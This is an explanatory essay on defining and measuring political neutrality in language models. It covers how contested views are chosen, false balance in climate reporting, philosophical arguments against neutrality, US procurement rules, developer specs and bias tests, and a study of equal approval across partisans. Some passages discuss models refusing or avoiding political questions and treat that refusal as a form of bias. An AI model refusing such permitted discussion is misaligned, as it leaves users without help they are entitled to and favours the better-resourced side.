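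Language models differ in which questions they treat as contested. Fisher and colleagues asked several models 48 questions based on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, expecting direct answers. Llama 3.3 gave several viewpoints in 15% of its replies, GPT-4o in 35%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 69% and DeepSeek's R1 in 77%. Newer models have replaced these, and GPT-4o labeled the replies, matching human annotators in 75% of those they checked. But differences this large suggest that the instruction "be impartial on contested questions" is incomplete unless it specifies which questions are contested.

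### How counting opinions returns

After deciding a question is contested, a developer still has to choose which positions an impartial reply should cover. The easiest way is to include the common ones, but then the selection mirrors the texts. Boykoff and Boykoff (2004), in *Balance as bias*, quote the sociologist Herbert Gans's observation that journalists usually achieve balance by identifying "the dominant, most widespread, or most vocal positions" and presenting both sides. A developer who chose the most vocal positions in a corpus would favour its most prolific writers.

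Suppose that residents hold four views on car-free streets, and the developer includes every view that at least 5% of them hold.

| View | Share of residents | Equal space | Proportional space |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad expansion | 60% | 33% | 61% |
| Expansion with exemptions | 30% | 33% | 31% |
| Keep current access | 8% | 33% | 8% |
| Reopen existing car-free streets to cars | 2% | None | None |

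Three views meet the threshold. If the developer gives them proportional space, the reply mirrors the residents almost exactly, apart from the missing 2%. If the developer gives them equal space instead, the reply treats the three impartially, but their inclusion still depended on how many residents held them.

Equal space also makes small differences in popularity matter a great deal. A view with 4.9% support gets no space, while one with 5.1% gets as much as the most popular view. In a random survey of 1,000 people, a view that 5.5% of the public holds would fall below the 5% threshold by chance more than a fifth of the time.

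A developer can't derive the 5% threshold from impartiality. A threshold of 10% would leave two views, and one of 1% would admit all four. The developer also has to choose what to count, such as residents or posts. If the 2% of residents who support reopening streets to cars each wrote ten times as many posts as each of the other residents, they would produce 17% of the posts, and their view would easily pass a 5% threshold based on posts. As with weighting texts by position, the result depends on how the developer groups the views.

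A criterion of evidence or reasonableness avoids this in principle. It would admit a view with 2% support and a good argument, and exclude one with 60% support that contradicts the evidence. In practice, somebody has to decide which views are reasonable. Fisher and colleagues note that John Rawls, from whom they take the idea of reasonable pluralism, deliberately left "reasonable" vague.

Anders and Shudak propose treating an issue as controversial when authoritative experts in the relevant fields can't agree. Tillson also favours requiring expert consensus before teachers present a claim as true, since most teachers depend on other people's expertise. Both proposals again require counting opinions, with experts as the reference population. Whether abortion counts as controversial could depend on which experts the developer consulted, such as doctors, lawyers, philosophers or theologians.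 The developer would also need another threshold, for how many dissenting experts keep a question open.

But counting experts can have a more limited purpose than counting the public. Expert agreement is evidence that a question has a well-supported answer, and other evidence can outweigh it. Tillson points out that Darwin's account of evolution could have been knowledge while scientists were still divided over it. A developer who treats agreement as evidence has reason to reconsider if the experts all relied on one flawed study, whereas a rule of including every view with more than 5% support takes no account of the quality of the arguments.

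Some liberal philosophers would instead restrict what public schools teach to what politically reasonable citizens can accept. Tillson (2023), in *On Deciding The Aims and Content of Public Schooling*, argues that this position either has absurd consequences or undermines itself when its defenders try to avoid them. A developer who applied the same restriction to a language model would still have to decide which citizens are reasonable. The developer could judge this by how common their views are, which brings back mirroring, or by whether they accept certain values, which somebody would have to choose.

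### False balance in climate reporting

If a developer mistakes a well-established fact for a contested question, impartial treatment produces false balance. Boykoff and Boykoff studied false balance in four leading US newspapers, the *Wall Street Journal* and the main dailies of New York, Washington and Los Angeles. A search for "global warming" returned 3,543 news stories from 1988 to 2002, and they analysed a sample of 636. They used reports by the United Nations' Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) as their main standard for what scientists thought.

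Of these stories, 340 covered whether human activity contributes to global warming.

| How the story covered the human contribution | Share of stories |
|---|---|
| Roughly equal attention to a human contribution and to purely natural causes | 52.65% |
| Both sides, with emphasis on a human contribution | 35.29% |
| Both sides, with emphasis on doubts about it | 6.18% |
| Only the case for a human contribution | 5.88% |

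Most of the coverage therefore presented the science as evenly disputed, although the IPCC found broad agreement. Coverage differed significantly from the scientific view in every year from 1990 to 2002, but not in 1988 or 1989. A summary on ScienceBlog offers a partial explanation: in 1989 and 1990, government officials, drawing on sceptics' claims, overtook scientists as the most cited sources. More people were publicly disputing the science, so the question had become more contested under the behavioural criterion, although the evidence for a human contribution had not weakened.

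Boykoff and Boykoff also examined coverage of what to do about warming. According to ScienceBlog, 78% of stories gave balanced accounts of options that ranged from cautious to urgent and from voluntary to mandatory. Boykoff and Boykoff count this balance as bias too, but the case for calling it bias is weaker here. Whether a government should impose mandatory limits depends partly on how people weigh present costs against future harm, which the IPCC's findings about causes can't settle. A story or a model reply could reasonably state the human contribution to warming as a fact and then treat the policy choice impartially.

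Discover's *Why Was U.S. Science Scared to Challenge ExxonMobil?* reports that a follow-up by Maxwell Boykoff found that balanced coverage had declined by 2005 and 2006, and that coverage overall no longer differed significantly from the scientific consensus.

The original study examined newspaper coverage but did not measure its effect on readers. A post on the blog Inkstain argues that balanced reporting had not been shown to distort public understanding, since surveys had repeatedly found strong public acceptance of the scientific consensus. This objection does not challenge the study's finding about coverage. Experiments have since largely confirmed that balanced stories lower readers' confidence in a scientific consensus.

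Mirroring would not have prevented the problem. Just over half of the sampled stories presented the human contribution as an even dispute, so a model that accurately reproduced them would have done so about as often.

### Is neutrality impossible?

Fisher and colleagues doubt that anyone can be neutral between contested positions, even with a good list of them. They draw partly on Iwasa's *The Impossibility of Political Neutrality* (2010), which defends and extends Joseph Raz's arguments.

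They argue that the political spectrum has no neutral midpoint, because a moderate view is also a position. Iwasa illustrates this with a state that supplies some measurable good. If one citizen wants −4 units and another wants 6, the state can stay equally far from both by supplying 1. If a third citizen wants 1, supplying 1 favours that person, and no amount is equally far from all three.

Iwasa adds that the state could approximate neutrality by supplying 1,000 units, an amount nobody wants. The distances would then be 1,004, 994 and 999, which are nearly equal as ratios. But the largest and smallest would differ by 10 units, compared with 5 when the state supplies 1 unit. Whether the state has become more neutral therefore depends on whether we compare the distances by ratio or by difference.

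The midpoint argument works against anyone who has to choose a point on the scale, as a state does when it sets a budget. A model can instead explain what all three citizens want and why, without recommending an amount. The argument shows that a moderate answer isn't automatically impartial, which gives developers a reason to be careful about rewarding replies for falling midway between left and right. It doesn't rule out treating several positions with equal care.

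Fisher and colleagues also argue that inaction favours the stronger side. Iwasa repeats an example from Alan Montefiore, in which two children ask their father to intervene in a quarrel. The older and stronger child will win whether the father refuses or helps both equally.

This is a good argument against treating refusal as neutral, since a model that declines to discuss a local vote leaves the better-funded campaign with its advantage. A model that sets out both cases does act, and it may help the weaker side more, because a campaign with professional writers gains little from another draft. Montefiore's example still shows that equal help can leave a contest unequal. But the father in that example is responsible for his younger child's welfare. A developer who took similar responsibility for the outcome of every political dispute would have to decide each time which side deserved more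 help, and would no longer be impartial.

Raz's argument about baselines is harder to answer. Whether an action helps or hinders someone depends on what we compare it with, and Raz holds that there are no rational grounds for preferring one baseline to the others. Suppose a model writes leaflets for both campaigns for months, then stops a week before the vote. It has treated both campaigns alike if the baseline is never having offered the service, but it has harmed whichever campaign relied on it more if the baseline is the week before it stopped. Anyone claiming that a model is impartial therefore needs to state the baseline as well as the parties.

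The last main step is that neutrality itself rests on values. Fisher and colleagues point to tolerance and civility, and Iwasa quotes the legal scholar Michael Perry, who says there is no neutral justification for neutral politics. Like Waldron's argument about equality and autonomy, this is correct, but it refutes only neutrality about everything. A judge can be impartial between two litigants without being neutral about whether courts should exist.

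Fisher and colleagues concede that neutrality of justification may be possible for people who accept values such as tolerance. *Teaching political philosophy and academic neutrality* similarly argues that university lecturers should be impartial but need not be neutral. An impartial model still rests on values that people who reject tolerance oppose, and its developer should admit this.

Fisher and colleagues also argue that nobody can properly evaluate neutrality, because consequences are uncertain and people can't fully know each other's intentions. Testers can avoid both problems by comparing only the model's replies, as they do in a swap test.

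### Neutrality by degrees

Fisher and colleagues conclude that developers should approximate neutrality, citing Raz's remark that neutrality "can be a matter of degree". In their 2025 Stanford HAI policy brief, *Toward Political Neutrality in AI*, they call this approximation essential for balanced interactions and for protecting users from manipulation. However, Iwasa reads Raz as denying that a state can even approximate neutrality between ideas of the good life.

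The two positions are compatible if the measure is specified. A model whose help to two campaigns differs by 10 points on a helpfulness scale is more impartial in that respect than one with a 40-point difference. But a model may have no overall degree of neutrality. When Graham and colleagues trained Gemma 3 on balanced answers, it moved closer to the midpoint on one measure and further from it on another.

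Fisher and colleagues describe eight techniques. A model can refuse to answer, avoid the question, present all reasonable views or label its own bias. Across many conversations, it can treat users and topics uniformly, reflect each user's views or come with an account of its biases. The eighth technique is to offer users models with different leanings to compare or choose between.

Avoidance can be less neutral than it looks. If a user asks how much of a budget should go to schools, a model could reply that school serves children from 5 to 18, which favours no position but doesn't help the user. Replying that schools currently get 30% would be more useful, but Fisher and colleagues warn that the user might take the figure as an endorsement of current spending.

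Reasonable pluralism comes closest to impartiality within a single reply. In their notation, where M is the model and x is the question, the reply contains every reasonable viewpoint:

M(x) = {y₁, y₂, …, yₘ}

This closely resembles Overton pluralism, as both require a complete list of the m viewpoints but not equal care for each. Long lists can overwhelm readers, and some questions, such as Fisher and colleagues' example "Who is the best president?", have too many answers for a useful overview.

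Uniform neutrality requires a model to respond in nearly the same way whatever it knows about the user or the political nature of the topic:

M(x | K) ≈ M(x | L)

Here K and L are two different sets of background information. If they describe users, the model should give a cyclist and a shopkeeper the same answer about car-free streets. A model that told everyone to support expanding car-free streets would meet this requirement, so treating users uniformly is not enough for impartiality. If K and L describe opposing politicians or positions, the requirement is closer to a swap test. Uniform treatment also makes a model less useful to people who want personal advice, such as which candidate best matches their priorities.

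Reflective neutrality gives each user answers that match their own leanings, so the reference population is a single person. Fisher and colleagues see this as a way to respect users' wishes without imposing one bias on everyone, but they warn that it may reinforce people's biases and reduce their exposure to opposing views. It treats the two sides symmetrically in one respect, because a user who changed sides would get the opposite answer. But each reply still favours a side because the user already does.

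Reflective neutrality can also produce the same totals as mirroring. Suppose 1,000 users each ask once about car-free streets, 700 of them in favour and 300 against. A reflective model gives each user an answer they agree with, so it gives 700 answers in favour and 300 against. We would expect the same totals from a mirroring model that samples answers at random in those proportions, but about 420 users, 210 supporters and 210 opponents, would get an answer they disagreed with.

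## Which meaning do governments and developers use, and how do their models score?

Governments and developers mostly use "neutral" to mean impartial, and they usually require accuracy separately. None of the definitions in this section requires a model to reproduce a population's opinions, although some base the attention each view deserves partly on proportions. A model's score depends on the test. When 7,434 Americans rated replies on divisive issues, most models' ordinary replies pleased liberals more than conservatives, while replies that argued both sides pleased the two groups about equally.

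### The executive order on "woke AI"

In July 2025 President Trump signed *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025), an executive order that lets federal agencies buy only language models built according to two "Unbiased AI Principles". It doesn't regulate what companies sell to anyone else.

The "truth-seeking" principle is a standard of accuracy that requires models to answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. The "ideological neutrality" principle is a form of impartiality. Under it, models must be nonpartisan tools that do not manipulate responses in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers must not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgements into outputs unless the user prompted those judgements or can readily find out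 about them.

The word "intentionally" limits the rule to what developers mean to do. A model can lean left simply because its training texts do, and its developer would not have broken the rule even if the model took the same side every time someone asked an open question.

The order makes an exception for visible judgements, and vendors can meet its transparency requirement by disclosing a model's specifications, its evaluations or its system prompt (the standing instructions that a developer gives it). A vendor could arguably sell a model that has partisan instructions and would fail a swap test, as long as the agency's staff could read those instructions.

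The order's preamble gives three examples of bias, and each involves a different standard. One model changed the race or sex of historical figures such as the Pope and the Vikings, which is inaccurate. Another refused to produce images celebrating the achievements of white people but produced them for other races, which is unequal treatment. A third asserted that a user should not "misgender" someone even to stop a nuclear apocalypse, which is a moral judgement rather than a factual error or a double standard.

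The only dogma the order names is DEI, which belongs to one side of American politics. A supporter could reply that the words "such as" make DEI an example, so the principle also covers right-wing dogmas. The preamble also counts "systemic racism" among the concepts of DEI, and whether a particular institution disadvantages one race is partly a factual question. One official could therefore decide that an accurate summary of the research breaches neutrality, while another could decide that leaving the research out breaches truth-seeking.

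### What agencies wrote into contracts

*Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), a memorandum from the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB), gives agencies instructions for carrying out the order. The memorandum, M-26-04, repeats both principles but leaves DEI out of their wording. Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies. The memorandum expires in December 2027 unless OMB decides otherwise.

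OMB asks mainly for documents. Every vendor must supply an acceptable use policy, a summary of the model or its data, guidance for users and a way to report outputs that violate the principles. An agency that wants more assurance can ask for the methods and results of the vendor's bias tests, such as tests that use pairs of prompts on political topics. The memorandum sets no minimum score.

The Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026) is stricter. Under its contract clause, a model must not "systematically favor or disfavor any political party, ideology, or viewpoint" unless a user explicitly asks for a particular perspective. The clause applies to the model's behavior, regardless of what its developer intended. Contractors must test for bias, with prompt pairs where feasible, check again every year, and correct at their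 own expense any bias the government finds.

Taken literally, "any viewpoint" includes the view that routine childhood vaccines are unsafe, but a model that follows the clause's duty of accuracy has to disfavour that view. The clause has no rule for separating contested questions from settled ones, so officials would have to judge for themselves.

The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for the rest of the government, moved in the opposite direction. Its first draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), contained both principles and again named DEI. It also let the government test models on undisclosed benchmarks of its own. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) reports that a revision in June kept the principles but dropped the reference to DEI. The final clause of September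 2026 replaced the principles with a single duty to make reasonable efforts towards accuracy and objectivity, according to Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026).

| Document | Duty of accuracy | Duty of neutrality | Names DEI in that duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive order, July 2025 | Yes | Yes, with an exception for judgements the user prompted or can find out about | Yes |
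| Budget office memorandum, December 2025 | Yes | Yes, with the same exception | No |
| GSA first draft, March 2026 | Yes | Yes, without that exception | Yes |
| Energy department clause, May 2026 | Yes | Yes, for the model's default behaviour | No |
| GSA second draft, June 2026 | Yes | Yes | No |
| GSA final clause, September 2026 | Yes, through reasonable efforts | No general duty | Not applicable |

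According to FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, the final clause still lets the government run automated tests for bias and "unsolicited ideological content". A company could therefore fail a neutrality test even if it never promised to be neutral. The government can also suspend a model at any time, and contractors have seven days to report any change that materially increases bias.

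The clause took effect on 19 October 2026, and MeriTalk's *GSA's New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect* reports that formal rulemaking will follow. Will's *'Hallelujah'* (2026) found that some people who had commented on the drafts were relieved but still worried about how the clause would work in practice.

### What developers promise

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls the Model Spec the company's formal framework for model behaviour. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, by the blogger thezvi, lists the rules of the 2025 version, which include "Assume an objective point of view" and "Present perspectives from any point of an opinion spectrum". The first sets an impartial default, and the second lets a user ask for one side's case. Maginative's *7 Key Takeaways from OpenAI's New Model Spec Update* adds that a model may not steer users by selectively emphasising or omitting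 key perspectives.

The 2025 rule on objectivity also told the model to explain how much support each view has and to give it attention accordingly. The rule therefore mixes the two meanings of neutrality, much as Wikipedia's policy does. It protects against false balance if "support" means evidence, but brings in mirroring if it means the number of people who hold a view.

Anthropic promises to treat opposing views with equal depth, engagement and quality, which is a definition of impartiality. In its constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, it asks the model to give balanced information on contested questions and generally not to volunteer opinions on divisive issues. Where the evidence is clear, Claude should say so plainly.

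When Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025, it said that leading models had historically leaned left because of the training data available on the internet, and that it wanted Llama to be able to articulate both sides of a contentious issue. Meta was thus seeking impartiality to correct a lean that it attributed to models mirroring their texts.

xAI presented Grokipedia, an encyclopedia written by its model Grok, as a more neutral alternative to Wikipedia. But *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* notes that Grokipedia offers no definition of neutrality to replace Wikipedia's, so nobody can check the claim against xAI's own standard.

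### How developers test their own models

Anthropic's main method, paired prompts, is a practical form of the swap test. The model answers two opposing requests in separate conversations, so neither reply can affect the other. Another language model, the grader, compares the replies for depth, tone and willingness to help. The tester repeats this for many topics and averages the results.

OpenAI grades replies against a written standard. According to *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs*, OpenAI took 100 topics from US party platforms and cultural disputes and wrote five questions on each from different political perspectives. One of the charged questions asks why so many young women are "brainwashed" into seeing children as a curse. OpenAI then wrote reference replies to illustrate its standard of objectivity and used them to develop the grading rules.

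The grader checks for five kinds of bias. MediaPost's *OpenAI Tests Political Bias In ChatGPT* describes four: dismissing the user's point of view, amplifying the user's political stance, presenting political opinions as the model's own, and choosing one viewpoint while omitting others. Particle.news' *OpenAI Says GPT-5 Cuts Political Bias by 30% in Internal Tests* gives the fifth, refusing without good reason, and reports that GPT-5 showed about 30% less bias than OpenAI's earlier models.

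The Decoder reports that GPT-5 stayed generally neutral on balanced or slightly slanted questions and showed moderate bias mainly on emotionally charged ones. It showed more bias on strongly liberal questions than on strongly conservative ones. OpenAI made these measurements itself, and newer models have since replaced GPT-5.

Each design can miss a kind of bias. Paired requests that name a side reveal little about how the model answers open questions, where it may still take a side. OpenAI's neutrally worded questions can detect this, but a grader that sees one reply at a time can miss a double standard, because each reply may look acceptable on its own.

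Paired prompts can also reward false balance, because a model would get full marks for arguing equally well that vaccines are safe and that they are dangerous.

Stray and colleagues object that the developers' tests consider only the American liberal–conservative divide, don't use human judges and don't rigorously define terms such as "balance" and "bias". They also call the tests proprietary and the methods opaque. That last complaint is too strong for Anthropic, because its paired requests are public and outside researchers have already used them as a benchmark.

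### How much the grader matters

*Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* shows how much a score can depend on the grader. The study collected articles from both encyclopedias on 1,394 politicians who had served in governments around the world. Four language models rated each article on a five-point scale from "strongly biased against" the politician to "strongly biased in favor".

The four judges together rated 39% of Grokipedia's articles and 29.7% of Wikipedia's as biased. But DeepSeek's model called 86.9% of all articles neutral, while Claude called only 25% neutral. Claude alone gave more than half of the verdicts of bias. A developer could therefore make a model look far more neutral just by changing the grader.

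The four judges agreed more on comparisons than on absolute scores. All of them, including Grok, which had written Grokipedia, found more bias in Grokipedia than in Wikipedia. On a scale from 0 to 2, the difference in average strength of bias was 0.239 when Claude judged and 0.041 when Grok did. The judges also rated Grokipedia as particularly favourable to politicians on the economic right and less favourable to social liberals, whom Wikipedia favoured.

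The judges' definition adds to the difficulty because it requires both proportional coverage and not taking sides, which can conflict. If most of the reliable coverage of a minister concerns a fraud conviction, a proportional article could look biased against the minister, but giving equal space to the minister's achievements would make it disproportionate. The scale records only whether an article is too favourable or too unfavourable, so a rating doesn't show which requirement the article failed to meet.

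### Neutrality as equal approval

Stray and colleagues have people on each side of a dispute grade the replies, instead of a model. They argue that neutrality is meant to keep both sides' trust, as it is for a mediator, so a neutral reply is one that both sides approve of as much as possible and about equally.

Let s₁(x, y) be the approval that one side gives to reply y after prompt x, and s₂(x, y) the approval that the other side gives. Some replies can't be improved for one side without making them worse for the other. These form the Pareto frontier, P(x). The neutral reply, y*, is the one on this frontier with the least imbalance between the sides:

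y* = argmin f(s₁(x, y), s₂(x, y)), for y in P(x)

In their study, the imbalance f is the absolute difference |s₁ − s₂|. They call the result the point of maximum equal approval.

The frontier excludes replies that treat both sides equally badly. Suppose supporters and opponents of car-free streets both score a refusal to discuss the topic at 0.30, and score a reply that argues both cases at 0.70 and 0.68 respectively. The refusal has the smaller gap between scores, but both sides prefer the other reply, so the refusal isn't on the frontier.

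This is a form of impartiality, but it depends on how readers react. A reply that treats both sides alike will fail if one side distrusts AI in general, and a reply that misleads both sides equally could pass. Stray and colleagues limit the second problem by studying only disputes about values, such as whether to tax carbon, and not factual ones, such as whether the climate is changing. They also hypothesize that opposing sides would punish each other's falsehoods.

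### 1,600 replies and 7,434 judges

The study covered 20 divisive issues in the United States, including abortion, gun control and immigration. For each issue, the researchers chose one survey question to separate the two sides and ten prompts based on Reddit posts, ranging from strongly in favour to strongly against. Each prompt received eight replies, for a total of 1,600.

Five of the eight replies were the default replies of five models. GPT-5.4 wrote the other three. Two of those were one-sided, one for each side, and the third was balanced, with a short paragraph for each side and a closing sentence that acknowledged reasonable disagreement.

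The researchers recruited 7,434 Americans through the online research platform Prolific. Each participant gave a position on four issues and rated one reply on each, without knowing which model had written it. The approval score measures agreement with the statement "I approve of this AI response", from 0 for "strongly disagree" to 1 for "strongly agree". The last column of the table is the share of the 20 issues on which that kind of reply came out as the neutral one.

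| Reply | Score from conservative side | Score from liberal side | Neutral reply on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, default | 0.64 | 0.70 | 10% of issues |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview, default | 0.62 | 0.69 | 15% |
| GPT-5.4, default | 0.60 | 0.72 | 15% |
| Grok 4.1, default | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0% |
| Llama Maverick, default | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0% |
| GPT-5.4, conservative case only | 0.74 | 0.48 | 0% |
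| GPT-5.4, liberal case only | 0.47 | 0.75 | 0% |
| GPT-5.4, balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 | 60% |

The balanced replies came closest to equal approval. Each side rated them just 0.06 lower on average than replies that argued only its own case, and the difference was 2% or less when the question was whether a reply was fair. This weakens the worry that partisan users would abandon a model that doesn't take their side, although rating one reply in a survey is different from choosing which chatbot to use every day.

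Approval fell much more on some issues, by 26% among conservatives on abortion and by 14% among liberals on moving money away from the police. Stray and colleagues attribute these drops to people's disapproval of including the other side at all. One participant wrote of school vouchers, "There are not two sides of this coin".

All the balanced replies came from GPT-5.4, so comparing them with that model's default replies shows the effect of the format most clearly. With the balanced format, conservatives' score rose by 0.08 and liberals' fell by 0.03. The study didn't test whether Claude or Gemini would have gained as much from the same instructions.

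All the default replies except Grok's leaned liberal on average, but most pleased conservatives more on school vouchers and on whether the First Amendment should protect hate speech. Charged prompts lowered approval, especially of default replies.

Grok's near-neutral average gap of 0.01 came partly from opposite leans cancelling out. Its defaults leaned liberal on abortion and universal basic income, and conservative on deportation and taxing the wealthy. Grok reached the Pareto frontier on only 5% of issues, and its defaults scored no better than a model that argued only one side, chosen at random. Judging by GPT-5.4's one-sided replies, such a model would have scored about 0.61 with both groups.

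A score of 0.68 lies between the midpoint of the scale and "agree"; it does not mean that 68% of people approved. Across the study's seven rating questions, participants gave the balanced replies an average of at least 0.75 in 42% of cases, compared with 37% for default replies.

The results for single issues are also less precise than the overall averages. Each combination of issue and kind of reply had about 186 ratings, or roughly 93 per side if the sides were equal. With typical variation between people, chance alone could produce a gap of up to about 0.09, so it is uncertain which reply is most neutral on a given issue.

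### Approval in proportion to group size

In a footnote, Stray and colleagues acknowledge that some people may prefer approval in proportion to the number of people on each side, and note that a different choice of f would allow this. That choice would bring back mirroring, because each group's share of the population would determine how far a reply should please it.

The study's results suggest how strong the effect could be. If 70% of a city favours car-free streets, proportional approval would require a reply to score 2.3 times as high with supporters as with opponents. Even the study's one-sided replies scored only about 1.5 to 1.6 times as high with their own side as with the other, so the closest available reply would be the one that argues only the majority's case. For any split more unequal than about 61/39, proportional approval would select one-sided replies like these, which leave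 out the minority's arguments.

The choice between equal and proportional approval would have mattered less in the study itself, because the researchers picked issues on which American opinion is closely divided. With a 52/48 split, nearly the same reply would satisfy both.

### One reply, different verdicts

Stray and colleagues explain that two other studies with human participants measure different things. Westwood, Grimmer and Hall (2025) asked people whether a reply favoured Democrats or Republicans, and also found a liberal slant. In a study with 1,208 participants, Poole-Dayan and colleagues (2026) developed OvertonScore, which measures what share of the views within the range of acceptable opinion a reply includes.

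The same reply can pass one of these tests and fail another. Suppose residents hold three acceptable views on car-free streets: expand them broadly, expand them with exemptions, or keep current access. The table shows the likely verdicts.

| Reply | Does it favour a party? | Equal and high approval? | Share of views covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declines to discuss the question | No | No, approval is low on both sides | None |
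| One short paragraph each for expanding and for keeping current access | No | Yes | Two of three |
| A long account of all three views | No | Uncertain, because readers may dislike the length | All |

Adding another view to a reply always raises its OvertonScore but may lower approval, either because the reply gets longer or because one group objects to the new view. Training a model on OvertonScore alone would tend to produce longer replies than training it on approval.

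Dividing judges by party can also give a different result from dividing them by their position on the issue. In the data from Stray and colleagues, opinions on labour unions and the death penalty were almost unrelated to the main liberal–conservative divide. A reply on the death penalty could therefore look neutral when judges are divided into Democrats and Republicans, even if supporters of the death penalty approved of the reply and opponents in both parties did not.
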